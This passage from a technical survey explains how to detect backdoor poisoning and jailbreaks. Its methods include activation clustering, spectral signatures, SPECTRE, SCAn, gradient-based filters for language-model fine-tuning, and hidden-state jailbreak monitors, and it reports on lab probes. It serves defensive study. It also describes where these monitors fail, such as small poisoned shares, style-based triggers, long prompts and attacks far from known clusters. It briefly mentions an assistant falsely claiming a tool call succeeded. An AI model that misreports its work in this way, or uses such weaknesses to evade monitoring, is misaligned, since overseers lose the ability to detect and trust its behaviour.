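where $H$ is the entropy. Suppose one classifier gives an image a 90% chance of being a cat and a 10% chance of being a dog, and another gives the reverse. The average is 50% for each, with an entropy of 1 bit, while each member's entropy is 0.47 bits, so the disagreement is 0.53 bits. If both classifiers say 50% for each class, it is zero. The score thus separates conflicting answers from shared doubt, but an unfamiliar input can cause either. Members that all drift towards the same constant prediction will not disagree.

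*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, includes a similar detector based on the variance of several predictors' outputs. It notes that the predictors often disagree more where training data are sparse, but recommends treating disagreement as a sign of their uncertainty rather than as a comprehensive anomaly score.

Training separate networks takes a lot of compute, so some ensembles share one network and differ only in their final layers, or heads. All the heads receive the same features, so if an anomalous input produces the same features as a familiar one, each head gives the same output for both. The heads also tend to become alike. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) countered this by requiring their weights to be perpendicular, which raised a measure of diversity from about 0.04 to 0.98 on one network and 0.97 on another. *Breaking Diversity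 Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) blurs about 30% of the training images and trains the heads to give different outputs on those and the correct labels on the rest. The heads' outputs may then differ on blurred images in particular, so the method should also be tested on other kinds of anomalies.

An operator with several encoders can also score each one separately instead of measuring how much they disagree. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives each encoder its own anomaly detector and bases the decision on whichever detector gives the strongest evidence of an anomaly. As in the batch tests, the threshold has to account for the added chance of a false alarm, since three independent detectors that each flag 5% of normal inputs would together flag about 14%. This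 method can catch an input that only one encoder represents as unusual. It can also catch an input that all the encoders place far from the training data in the same way, which a disagreement score would miss.

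## Finding poisoned training examples by clustering activations

All the detectors described so far compare a new input with reference data assumed to be normal. If someone has poisoned the training set, the reference data may already contain the trigger, and inputs with the trigger will then get a low distance score. To find the poisoned examples, we can instead look within each class for a group that the network represents differently from the rest.

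### Why a poisoned example stands apart

A network trained to classify stop signs with a yellow note on them as speed-limit signs uses different features for them than for genuine speed-limit signs. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) argue that this difference should survive training because the network still needs the features that distinguish ordinary stop signs from speed-limit signs.

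Training may also exaggerate the difference. The trigger predicts the label perfectly on its own, so responding to it strongly lowers the training loss. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) found the signal from poisoned images too weak to detect in the raw pixels, but the same method worked on the features of many later layers.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) give more direct evidence that the trigger dominates in *Demon in the Variant*. They added 200 poisoned images, all from a single class, to the training data of a traffic-sign recogniser, where they made up 0.5% of the data. The network then assigned the attacker's label to more than half of the images from all classes when they carried the trigger. When the researchers pasted the trigger onto random images that belonged to no class, it worked 98.7% of the time. The network had apparently learned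 a separate rule for the trigger that barely depended on the rest of the image.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) named the resulting pattern latent separability in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. The assumption is that poisoned and clean examples of the target class form separate clusters in the features, while every other class forms only one. The researchers confirmed it on CIFAR-10 for a varied set of published attacks, but also showed that an attacker can deliberately remove the separation.

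### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues' method, activation clustering, needs no clean data. It has five steps:

1. Train the network on the suspect data and record the last hidden layer's representation of every training example.
2. Group the representations by label. Chen and colleagues use the label that the trained network predicts, which for training examples is nearly always the one in the dataset.
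3. Reduce each group to ten dimensions, because distances become less informative in very high-dimensional spaces. They use independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the data vary independently.
4. Split each group in two with k-means. This algorithm starts with two centres, assigns each point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.
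5. Decide whether one of the two clusters is poison.

The last step is necessary because k-means returns two clusters whether or not the class contains poison. Chen and colleagues propose three ways to judge the clusters.

The simplest way to judge whether a cluster is poisoned is by its size. For example, if an attacker could have poisoned at most 15% of a class, a cluster containing much more than 15% of that class is probably clean.

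The silhouette score measures how distinct the clusters are. For each example, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the members of the other one. Its silhouette is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

and the score for the class is the average over all its examples. With $a=2$ and $b=8$ the silhouette is 0.75, a clear separation. With $a=4$ and $b=4.4$ it is 0.09, so the two clusters are really one.

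The third way is to retrain the network without the suspect cluster, then use the new network to classify the examples in that cluster. Let $l$ be the number of examples that get their original label, and $p$ the number that get the most common other label. The ratio $l/p$ should be high for a clean cluster and low for a poisoned one, because a network trained without the trigger classifies a stop sign with a note on it as a stop sign. This test also identifies the class the poisoned examples came from.

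The original experiments covered MNIST's handwritten digits, five classes of traffic sign and a set of film reviews. With 10% of each digit class poisoned, clustering the activations correctly sorted 99.97% of the digits into poisoned and clean, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw images. The method made no mistakes on traffic signs with 15% or 33% of a class poisoned, or on reviews with 10% poisoned. Chen and colleagues could not plant a backdoor in the traffic-sign network with 10% or less of a class poisoned.

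They then applied the three tests to ten classes, each with and without poison.

| Test | With poison | Without poison |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the class in the smaller cluster | 9–29% | 30–47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09–0.33 | 0.07–0.11 |
| $l/p$ after retraining | 0–0.13 | 3.5–315.5 |

Retraining separates poisoned classes from clean ones by a wide margin, but it requires training a new network for each suspect cluster. The silhouette scores overlap, so the suggested threshold of 0.10 to 0.15 misses some poisoned classes. Comparing cluster sizes worked in all ten classes, but by a narrow margin. The 29% figure comes from a class in which 30% of the examples were poisoned.

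An operator can also look at the clusters directly. In the film reviews, the attackers added a made-up signature to the end of positive reviews as a trigger and labelled those reviews negative. The smaller cluster contained 479 reviews, and its most typical words included the signature and, oddly for reviews labelled negative, "good" and "fun". The operator can then delete the poisoned examples and retrain, or correct their labels and continue training. On MNIST, continuing training took 14 passes through the relabelled examples, compared with 80 passes through the full dataset to train from scratch.

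Tang and colleagues later tested activation clustering on a much larger scale, with 1,376 backdoored traffic-sign networks and 320 backdoored CIFAR-10 networks. At a threshold that caught 99.5% of the poisoned classes, it falsely flagged none of the clean ones. This is the best evidence that latent separability holds for ordinary triggers, at least when there are many poisoned examples.

### When k-means finds the wrong split

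Suppose a class contains 5,000 clean images and 500 poisoned ones. K-means looks for the split that most reduces the total squared distance between the images and their cluster's centre. Splitting a group into parts of $n_1$ and $n_2$ images, with means a distance $\Delta$ apart, reduces it by

$$\frac{n_1n_2}{n_1+n_2}\,\Delta^2 .$$

Separating the poison therefore gains about $455\,\Delta^2$. But k-means could also split the class along some natural difference, such as light against dark backgrounds. If the images are normally distributed along that direction with standard deviation $s$, splitting them in half gains about $0.64\,n s^2$, which is $3{,}500\,s^2$ for 5,500 images. Separating the poison gains more if $\Delta$ is greater than about $2.8\,s$. The smaller cluster then contains 500 of the 5,500 images, or 9%, and all three tests should flag it.

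With only five poisoned images, separating them reduces the squared error by about $5\,\Delta^2$, while splitting the class into light and dark images still reduces it by about $3{,}200\,s^2$. The poisoned images would have to be about 25 standard deviations away for k-means to separate them. Otherwise k-means returns a light half and a dark half, the five images end up in one or both, and the class looks clean.

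Five poisoned images are usually too few to plant a backdoor. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) varied the number of poisoned images in a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000, using a single coloured pixel as the trigger. The trigger worked 0.1% of the time with 15 poisoned images, 33% with 62, and 63% with 125. Poisoning is dangerous when there are enough poisoned images to plant the backdoor but too few to form a cluster that the detector can find.

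### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues avoid splitting the class and instead score each example. For every class, they subtract the mean representation $\bar h$, find the direction $v$ in which the representations vary most, and compute

$$\tau_i=\big((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2 .$$

They then remove the highest-scoring examples and retrain from scratch. The number removed from each class is 1.5 times an assumed upper limit on the number of poisoned examples.

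This works if $v$ points roughly from the clean images to the poisoned ones. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the class and $\Delta$ now the vector between the two means. The covariance of the mixed class is

$$\Sigma=(1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_{\text{clean}}+\varepsilon\Sigma_{\text{poison}}+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^\top .$$

The last term is the spectral signature, the variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$ that the poisoned examples add along the line between the means. If this variance is large enough compared with the ordinary variation, $v$ must align more closely with that line.

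Tran and colleagues proved a condition that suffices. Suppose neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. If

$$\|\Delta\|^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

some threshold along $v$ leaves less than a share $\varepsilon$ of each group on the wrong side. The required gap between the means is thus $\sigma\sqrt{6/\varepsilon}$, which doubles whenever the poisoned share falls to a quarter.

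| Poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones | Poisoned share | Gap that guarantees separation |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9.1% | 8.1 $\sigma$ |
| 250 | 4.8% | 11.2 $\sigma$ |
| 125 | 2.4% | 15.7 $\sigma$ |
| 50 | 1.0% | 24.6 $\sigma$ |
| 5 | 0.1% | 77.5 $\sigma$ |

The method can succeed with smaller gaps, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the best constant. But any version of the argument is weaker when the poisoned share is small, because the variance that poisoning adds is roughly proportional to that share.

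In their main CIFAR-10 experiments, they planted each of eight backdoors twice, once with 250 poisoned images and once with 500. The method removed all the poisoned images in nine of the 16 cases and left at most 57 in each of the others. After retraining, the triggers' success rate was at most about one percentage point higher than in a network trained without poison. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 92 to 93%, even though the method discards examples from every class. With an assumed limit of 250 poisoned images, it removes 3,750 images, of which at least 3,500 are clean.

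Tran and colleagues tested their method on a class with natural subgroups, where the direction of greatest variance could separate the subgroups instead of the poisoned images. They merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", poisoned it with automobiles, and removed every poisoned image. Because the network wasn't trained to tell cats from dogs, their representations probably stayed close together. One NeurIPS reviewer of *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) was still concerned that nobody had checked whether harmless outliers would mislead the algorithm.

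### SPECTRE: removing the ordinary variation first

The direction of greatest variance is often the one in which clean images vary most. Suppose a class has 5,000 clean images with a variance of 100 along one direction and 1 along another, and 125 poisoned images lie 10 units from the clean mean along the second. The poisoned images raise the variance along the second direction only to about 3.4. The spectral method therefore scores images along the first direction and misses the poisoned ones, even though they are ten standard deviations from the clean mean along the second.

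SPECTRE whitens the features, meaning it rescales them so that clean images have the same variance in every direction. The poison's direction then has a variance of 3.4, against 1 elsewhere. The Mahalanobis distance makes the same correction, but here the defender has no clean data for estimating the covariance. Using the covariance of the whole class would also scale the poison's direction to a variance of 1, so it would no longer stand out.

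Hayase and colleagues therefore use a robust estimator. It assumes the clean features are Gaussian, identifies ways the data vary more than a Gaussian would, discards the most extreme points, and repeats until the excess is gone. In one test with 125 poisoned images, SPECTRE caught none without whitening, 51 with ordinary whitening, and more than 120 with robust whitening.

Robust estimation needs many examples, so SPECTRE first reduces the 4,096 features to at most 100 dimensions. It then scores each image by its squared length after whitening, giving extra weight to directions that still have unusually high variance. No single number of dimensions worked for all attacks, so SPECTRE tries several and keeps the one with the highest average score. It picks the poisoned class in the same way, and found the right class for every attack with a success rate above one third.

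The table shows how many poisoned CIFAR-10 images each method removed. The poisoned images in the lower four rows have correct labels, so checking the labels would not reveal them.

| Trigger and label | Poisoned images | Trigger works without a defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, wrong label | 500 | 94% | 471 | 375 | 500 |
| One pixel, wrong label | 250 | 89% | 103 | 54 | 249 |
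| One pixel, wrong label | 125 | 63% | 0 | 11 | 122 |
| One pixel, wrong label | 62 | 33% | 0 | 2 | 59 |
| Corner patches, correct label | 500 | 88% | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Corner patches, correct label | 250 | 93% | 250 | 140 | 250 |
| Corner patches, correct label | 125 | 84% | 1 | 17 | 125 |
| Corner patches, correct label | 62 | 86% | 0 | 5 | 62 |

Each method removed 1.5 times as many images as there were poisoned ones. For activation clustering, Hayase and colleagues supplied the method with the identity of the cluster that held more poison but removed only a random sample from it, so the figures understate how many poisoned images deleting the whole cluster would remove.

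The older methods did better on the 250 correctly labelled images than on the 250 mislabelled ones, so correct labels alone did not defeat them. But spectral signatures caught only 47 of 250 images in another correctly labelled attack, made with an image generator. The greater danger is that the corner patches still worked 86% of the time with 62 poisoned images, far too few for either older method to detect.

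Spectral signatures did worse here than in Tran and colleagues' own tests, which used different triggers and classes. The choice of classes matters a lot. In nine further pairs of classes, each with 125 images poisoned with a one-pixel trigger, spectral signatures removed between 0 and 94 of the poisoned images, and SPECTRE removed between 118 and 125. SPECTRE's advantage is therefore well established for simple triggers on CIFAR-10, though SPECTRE failed on some pairs when the attack used several variants of its trigger.

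### SCAn: learning from the other classes

Tang and colleagues' detector, SCAn (Statistical Contamination Analyzer), uses information from all classes to judge each one. It models a representation as

$$h=\mu_c+e,$$

where $\mu_c$ is the identity of class $c$ and $e$ is variation, such as lighting or pose, with the same distribution in every class. SCAn estimates the covariance $S$ of this variation from a small set of clean images. It then splits each class into two groups and asks how much better two means fit than one:

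$$J=\sum_i\Big[(h_i-\mu_c)^\top S^{-1}(h_i-\mu_c)-(h_i-\mu_{g(i)})^\top S^{-1}(h_i-\mu_{g(i)})\Big],$$

where $\mu_{g(i)}$ is the mean of the group containing example $i$. This is essentially the quantity that k-means tries to increase, measured in Mahalanobis units. A light and a dark half no longer gain much, because $S$ already accounts for lighting. SCAn flags a class only if its $J$ is far above the median for all classes, so a modest gain that every class shares does not raise an alarm.

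SCAn still worked when the clean set was only 0.3% of the dataset, and when up to 17% of the supposedly clean images were poisoned. Its main advantage is in detecting triggers that work only on images of one class, which leave the representations of poisoned images mixed with those of clean ones. When each method was set to catch 95% of such backdoors in traffic-sign networks, activation clustering wrongly flagged 77.5% of clean classes and SCAn 0.15%. SCAn's statistical model is better suited to datasets whose classes vary in similar ways, such as faces or traffic signs, than to those where one class is a single product and another is "miscellaneous".

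### Failures without a clever attacker

Clean classes can split unevenly. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, flags the smaller cluster only if it contains at most 35% of the class. On clean CIFAR-10 data, this rule flagged nothing in three of five training runs, but it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 images in the other two. It would also have flagged the smaller clusters in two of Chen and colleagues' clean digit classes, which split 70 to 30.

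Poisoned examples can be as hard to find when there are too many as when there are too few. Tamang poisoned a share of the whole CIFAR-10 dataset and gave every poisoned image the same label. The class with that label already had 5,000 images, so poisoning 10% of the dataset added another 5,000, and half of the class was then poisoned.

| Share of dataset poisoned | Share of target class poisoned | Spectral signatures (AUROC) | Poison caught by clustering |
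|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 92% |
| 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 96% |
| 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0% |

Clustering flagged nothing in the last row because neither half of the class was below the 35% size limit. The spectral score probably fails because the class mean lies midway between the two groups, so both are equally far from it. The backdoor worked 97% of the time. Counting the examples in each class would have exposed this attack, because one class had become twice as large as the others.

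The choice of layer matters too. Chen and colleagues got the best results from the last hidden layer, but *FLARE* (2024) found that no single layer separates poisoned examples reliably. One backdoor that changes the label of every class was visible in early and middle layers but faded in deeper ones. Another, which warps the image slightly instead of adding a patch, was hardly visible in most layers.

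When poisoned examples have no distinct trigger, the network has no separate feature to learn. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) tested activation clustering on three models trained to write code, with 5 to 20% of the training examples poisoned. The method either missed many poisoned examples or discarded large amounts of clean data, and it raised false alarms on clean datasets. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) tested trigger-based attacks on code models, and every attack worked 100% of the time, even with only 1% of the training data poisoned.

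### Poisoned fine-tuning data for language models

Fine-tuning data for a language model usually have no class labels, so a detector has to cluster all the examples together. CUBE, a 2022 method, does this with hidden representations. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested CUBE on Meta's Llama-2-7B with 10% of the fine-tuning examples poisoned. The tests covered four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger: rare words, a fixed sentence, words spread over several parts of the prompt, and a biblical writing style.

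Removing the examples that CUBE flagged stopped the backdoor in all 16 combinations. On the WebQA dataset, CUBE flagged every poisoned example, but only about 35% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, so it discarded roughly a fifth of the clean data. The fine-tuned model's accuracy on WebQA fell by up to five percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues' own method replaces the representation with the gradient, the change that an example would make to the model's output weights during training. The idea is that a clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does, which needs changes in few directions, while a poisoned one must also link the trigger to the attacker's text. For each example they take the 16 largest singular values of the gradient, which measure its size in different directions, divide them by their sum to get shares $p_j$, and compute

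$$\bar H=-\frac{1}{\ln 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16}p_j\ln p_j .$$

The score is near 0 when one direction dominates and near 1 when all 16 contribute equally. It was higher for poisoned examples. It needs no clusters, so it does not depend on poisoned examples being a minority. It flagged every poisoned example, and on WebQA about 55% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. GraCeFul, which clusters gradients, missed about 11% of the poisoned examples on WebQA but flagged almost no clean ones, and the model still did not learn the backdoor. For these attacks, gradients appear to be a better basis for filtering than hidden representations.

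Filters that only look for unusual text may miss every poisoned example. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples, then tested three text anomaly detectors and a language model that judged quality. Most configurations caught none of the poisoned examples, which were fluent, on topic and harmless in content, so their text did not look unusual.

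*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) examines the fine-tuned model instead of the data. It runs the same unlabelled prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and compares the hidden representations. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a representation down into separate features, helps remove differences that are only stylistic. The method distinguished contaminated from benign fine-tuning with an AUROC of 1.000 when 1% of the data were poisoned, while harmful text appeared in the outputs only when more than 7.5% were poisoned.

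*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) had less success with internal activity. It compares the next-token predictions of a model and its fine-tuned version to find which task, such as summarisation, someone has poisoned. Comparing their hidden representations worked no better. The two results concern different questions, since a change can reveal contamination without revealing which task it affects. Neither method identifies the poisoned examples, so the operator would still have to search the data or discard the model.

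### Catching triggers at run time

Operators often use models that someone else trained and have no training data to search, but they can still check incoming inputs for triggers. SCAn can do this by adding each new input to its class, splitting the class again, and raising an alarm if the class now looks contaminated and the input falls in the group with fewer clean images. But it becomes reliable only after about 50 triggered inputs, and by then the attacker may have succeeded many times.

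Two older methods can detect the first triggered input that appears, because they test how strongly the trigger controls the prediction. STRIP blends the input with other images and checks how much the predictions vary. A normal photograph loses its label in most of the blends, but the predictions for a triggered input vary little because the trigger keeps producing the attacker's label. SentiNet cuts out the part of the image that most influenced the prediction, pastes it onto other images, and checks whether their predicted labels change.

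Tang and colleagues compared the three on ordinary triggers. The table gives the share of normal images that raised a false alarm.

| Detector | Traffic signs, 95% of triggers caught | Traffic signs, 99.5% caught | CIFAR-10, 95% caught | CIFAR-10, 99.5% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAn | 0.20% | 0.74% | 0.19% | 0.34% |
| SentiNet | 0.08% | 0.09% | 0% | 0.05% |
| STRIP | 1.82% | 6.60% | 0% | 0% |

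These rates are low, but if only one input in 10,000 carries a trigger, even a false-alarm rate of 0.2% means that more than 95% of alarms are false.

Run-time defence is harder for language models because a trigger may be a style rather than a fixed string. Zhao and colleagues tested ONION, which deletes words that make a prompt less predictable. It cut the success rate of some rare-word triggers on WebQA to 6% or less, but the biblical-style trigger still worked at least 92% of the time on all four datasets. CleanGen, which intervenes while the model writes its answer, kept every trigger's success rate below 0.5%, but it lowered accuracy on the NQ dataset from about 75% to 33%.

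*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) uses internal representations and assumes nothing about the trigger. The method fine-tunes a publicly available model to reproduce the suspect model's representations on a small set of harmless text. The copy learns the ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one, since the harmless text does not contain the trigger. A prompt's anomaly score is the remaining difference between the two models' representations. Prompts that resemble the trigger also score high, so a defender can notice a problem without guessing the exact trigger. The method reliably revealed hidden behaviour in both third-party and custom models. Scoring each prompt requires running a second model, so the method is better suited to an audit or a sample of traffic than to a busy service.

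Some triggers exist without any poisoning. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 ordinary models from the internet and found 315 natural backdoors, at least one in each model. In one model that classifies film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the classification of 90% of the test reviews from positive to negative. They attribute such triggers mainly to the make-up of the training data. Since no examples were poisoned, there is no poisoned cluster to find. They report that run-time detectors designed for planted triggers are also less effective against natural ones.

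## Flagging adversarial prompts and unfamiliar behaviour in language models

Language models can misbehave without a trigger. Jailbreaks work on models with clean training data, and some failures involve no attacker, as when an assistant tells a user that a tool call succeeded although it returned an error. Detectors for these cases use the same distance scores as image detectors, but their designers must choose which of the model's many representations to read and what to count as normal.

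### What changes with text

An image classifier produces one penultimate-layer representation per image, but a 40-layer language model produces 800,000 representations for a 20,000-token conversation, one for each token at each layer.

Detectors usually use the last token's representation. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this choice with a guard model, a classifier trained on labelled examples to judge whether a conversation is safe. The guard model alone caught 38.8% of unsafe conversations on average. Adding a Mahalanobis distance computed from its last-token representations raised this to 44.8%, but averaging the representations over all tokens gave 39.3%. Using last-token representations from the original model, before it was trained as a guard, gave 39.4%. The guard computes its verdict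 from the last token, so training probably concentrates safety-related information there.

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that asking the model about the property of interest before reading its activations made classifiers more accurate, especially when there were few labelled examples or the test data differed from the training data.

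The best layer for flagging harmful prompts is often not the last. In *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA, a model that takes both images and text. They scored each query by how far its last-token representation pointed in a direction associated with refusing. Harmful and harmless queries were mixed together in the early layers and furthest apart in layers 22 to 24. In the final layer, many harmful queries had lower refusal scores than harmless ones.

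Conversations also have no fixed classes, so a detector usually fits either a single Gaussian to all normal conversations, whatever their topic, or one Gaussian to harmless conversations and another to harmful ones.

The meaning of "out of distribution" is also less clear for language models. An ImageNet classifier is trained on a known list of images, but a large language model has been trained on much of the public internet, probably including discussions of known jailbreaks, so almost any text resembles something in its training data. Feng and colleagues define the term relative only to the later training that teaches a model how to behave. By this definition, a conversation is out of distribution if it shows a kind of failure that no example in that training covered, even if the text is ordinary.

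### Anomaly detectors and probes

Monitors that read a model's activations fall into two groups that are easy to confuse. An anomaly detector learns from normal data only, and its score rises with any departure from them. A probe learns from labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. The simplest kind computes

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

where training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $p$ is near 1 for harmful examples and near 0 for harmless ones.

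A linear probe measures displacement in one direction, $w$. Suppose harmless conversations have a mean of $(0,0)$ and a standard deviation of 1 along each axis, and known attacks cluster around $(6,0)$, so the probe learns a $w$ that points along the first axis. A new attack at $(0,6)$ gets the same probe score as a typical harmless conversation, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is 36, far above normal. An anomaly detector that uses this distance would flag the attack, but it would also flag a harmless conversation in an unfamiliar language, which could land at $(0,6)$ too.

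The probe is much better than a Mahalanobis distance at detecting attacks that resemble known ones, because it ignores ordinary variation in other directions. The Mahalanobis distance includes that variation, which can hide the displacement an attack causes.

In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) trained a separate classifier for each layer on compressed activations from labelled prompts. Jailbreaks and harmless prompts formed clearly separate groups in several open models. They then skipped the layers where a prompt's jailbreak signal was strongest. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training removed, this blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts.

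A monitor can clearly separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts without detecting harmful content. If the jailbreaks in a test are long role-playing stories and the harmless prompts are short questions, a classifier can separate them by length or style. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a monitor with an AUROC of 0.998 as evidence that a high score need not mean the monitor identifies malicious content.

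### Detecting jailbreaks from hidden states

*HiddenDetect* uses a language model's internal representations, often called hidden states, to detect jailbreaks without training a classifier. It measures how strongly the model's middle and late layers signal refusal. This can catch a jailbreak that the model internally represents as harmful but answers anyway, though it is likely to miss one that no layer represents as harmful.

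*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports AUROCs of at least 0.9997 for its detector on five kinds of attack against LLaVA. GradSafe-Adapt, the detector used for comparison, ranged from 1.000 on one attack to 0.056 on another, which is far worse than guessing. A good result on one attack is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on others.

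#### Distance to two clusters

Detectors fitted only to harmless inputs tend to mistake unfamiliar harmless inputs for attacks, according to Hua, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*. To avoid this, they learn a projection that separates harmless from malicious examples, then compare a new input's distance to each group, using either the Mahalanobis distance or nearest neighbours. They report the best results to date in a test with attack types missing from the training data.

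A simple contrastive score is $d_{\text{harmless}}-d_{\text{harmful}}$, the difference between the squared Mahalanobis distances to the two clusters. Suppose a harmless question about an obscure dialect has a distance of 900 from the harmless cluster and 910 from the harmful one. A detector with a threshold of 600 on the first distance would flag the question, but the question's contrastive score is only −10. A jailbreak with distances of 700 and 400 scores 300. The contrastive score reduces false alarms, but it can miss a new kind of attack that is far from both clusters, because such an attack can also score close to zero.

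#### Watching the answer as it forms

A harmful answer eventually has to contain harmful content, even if the prompt disguises its purpose. In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the hidden states of jailbreak prompts often lay among those of harmless prompts, but the hidden states of the answers moved towards the harmful cluster as the model wrote. Vicuna 7B's answers drifted almost immediately, but Llama 2 7B's stayed in the normal region for more than 37 tokens.

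TrajGuard tracks this drift in four steps:

1. Fit one Gaussian to 8,000 harmless instructions and another to 10,000 harmful ones, in each of the eight layers that best separate jailbreaks.
2. For every token of the answer, compute the contrastive score in each layer. Average it over the last eight tokens after discarding extreme values, then average over the layers and smooth the result over time.
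3. If the result stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, pause the answer and ask a language model whether the text so far is harmful. By default, the judge is the monitored model itself.
4. Stop the answer if the judge calls it unsafe. Otherwise, reset the score and continue.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection, disguised with 12 kinds of jailbreak. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded. Qwen3Guard, a guard model, read only the prompt in this test.

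| Model | No defence | Qwen3Guard | TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52% | 7% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 8% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 75% | 9% | 10% |
| Vicuna 7B | 75% | 8% | 5% |

The comparison favours TrajGuard somewhat, since a guard model that also read the answers would probably catch more. TrajGuard was less effective against requests written in cipher, whose average success rate fell only from 29% to 14%. The success rate of GCG, which appends an optimised string of characters to the request, fell from 96–99% to at most 3%.

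Most of the precision comes from the judge. On two sets of harmless requests, the hidden-state score alone raised Vicuna's false-positive rate by 18.4 percentage points, but adding the judge cut that increase to 1.0. Running the judge every 40 tokens without the hidden-state score gave the same false-positive rate but took about four times as long as using both (750 milliseconds per answer instead of 190). The comparison did not measure how many attacks each version stopped, so it shows that using hidden states to decide when to call the judge saves time, but not that they catch attacks the judge would miss.

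### What laboratories reported in 2026

The monitors that AI companies described in 2026 are mostly probes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Anthropic for detecting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations of every layer at every token. If its score is high enough, a separate language model trained as a classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

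Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, from December 2025, without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. The system needed about one fortieth of the computation that a single classifier would need to read all the traffic. Errors by the probe and the external classifier were more independent of each other than errors by two external classifiers, which makes the probe and classifier a good pair for a two-stage check. Probes that read fewer layers let more attacks through.

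Long prompts are a particular problem for probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tested Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. A simple linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of long ones. If 100 harmful tokens score 9 each and the other 899,900 score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

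Google DeepMind addressed this by averaging over ten-token windows and taking the highest result. A probe that did this, trained only on short prompts, missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts. A variant that used the highest-scoring individual tokens caught every long attack but flagged 44% of long harmless prompts, because a long prompt has many chances to trigger a false alarm. The windowed probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini.

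*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison between a probe and a text monitor. The probe, built for Reflection AI's Beam model, has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a running memory of the conversation. Alfano and colleagues trained it on more than a million labelled chunks, each a single request, action or explanation. The text monitor is Kimi K3, a large language model that judges each chunk in context. They set both thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set.

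| Measured on new data | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Conversations with harm caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Ordinary coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The probe is much better at locating harm within a conversation but only slightly better at identifying which conversations contain harm. Part of its advantage on chunks comes from flagging more chunks overall, including more harmless ones, mostly in conversations that also contain harm. Alfano and colleagues inspected these apparent errors and found that many looked harmful. In the coding sessions, Kimi K3 judged whole sessions rather than chunks, so the comparison in the last row is rougher.

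The accuracy of Beam's probe was still rising at a million labelled chunks. The probe caught 97.8% of harmful conversations from the synthetic campaign and 92.5% of those from real use, where it also flagged more harmless conversations. Alfano and colleagues also cite activation classifiers that OpenAI described in November 2026 and monitors that the interpretability company Goodfire built for Kimi K3.

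*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) notes that the Anthropic and Google DeepMind systems look for misuse by people, not misbehaviour by the model. These probes also need labelled examples of the harm they are meant to detect. Neither paper tests whether an anomaly detector would help detect harms that nobody thought to label.

### The MOOD benchmark

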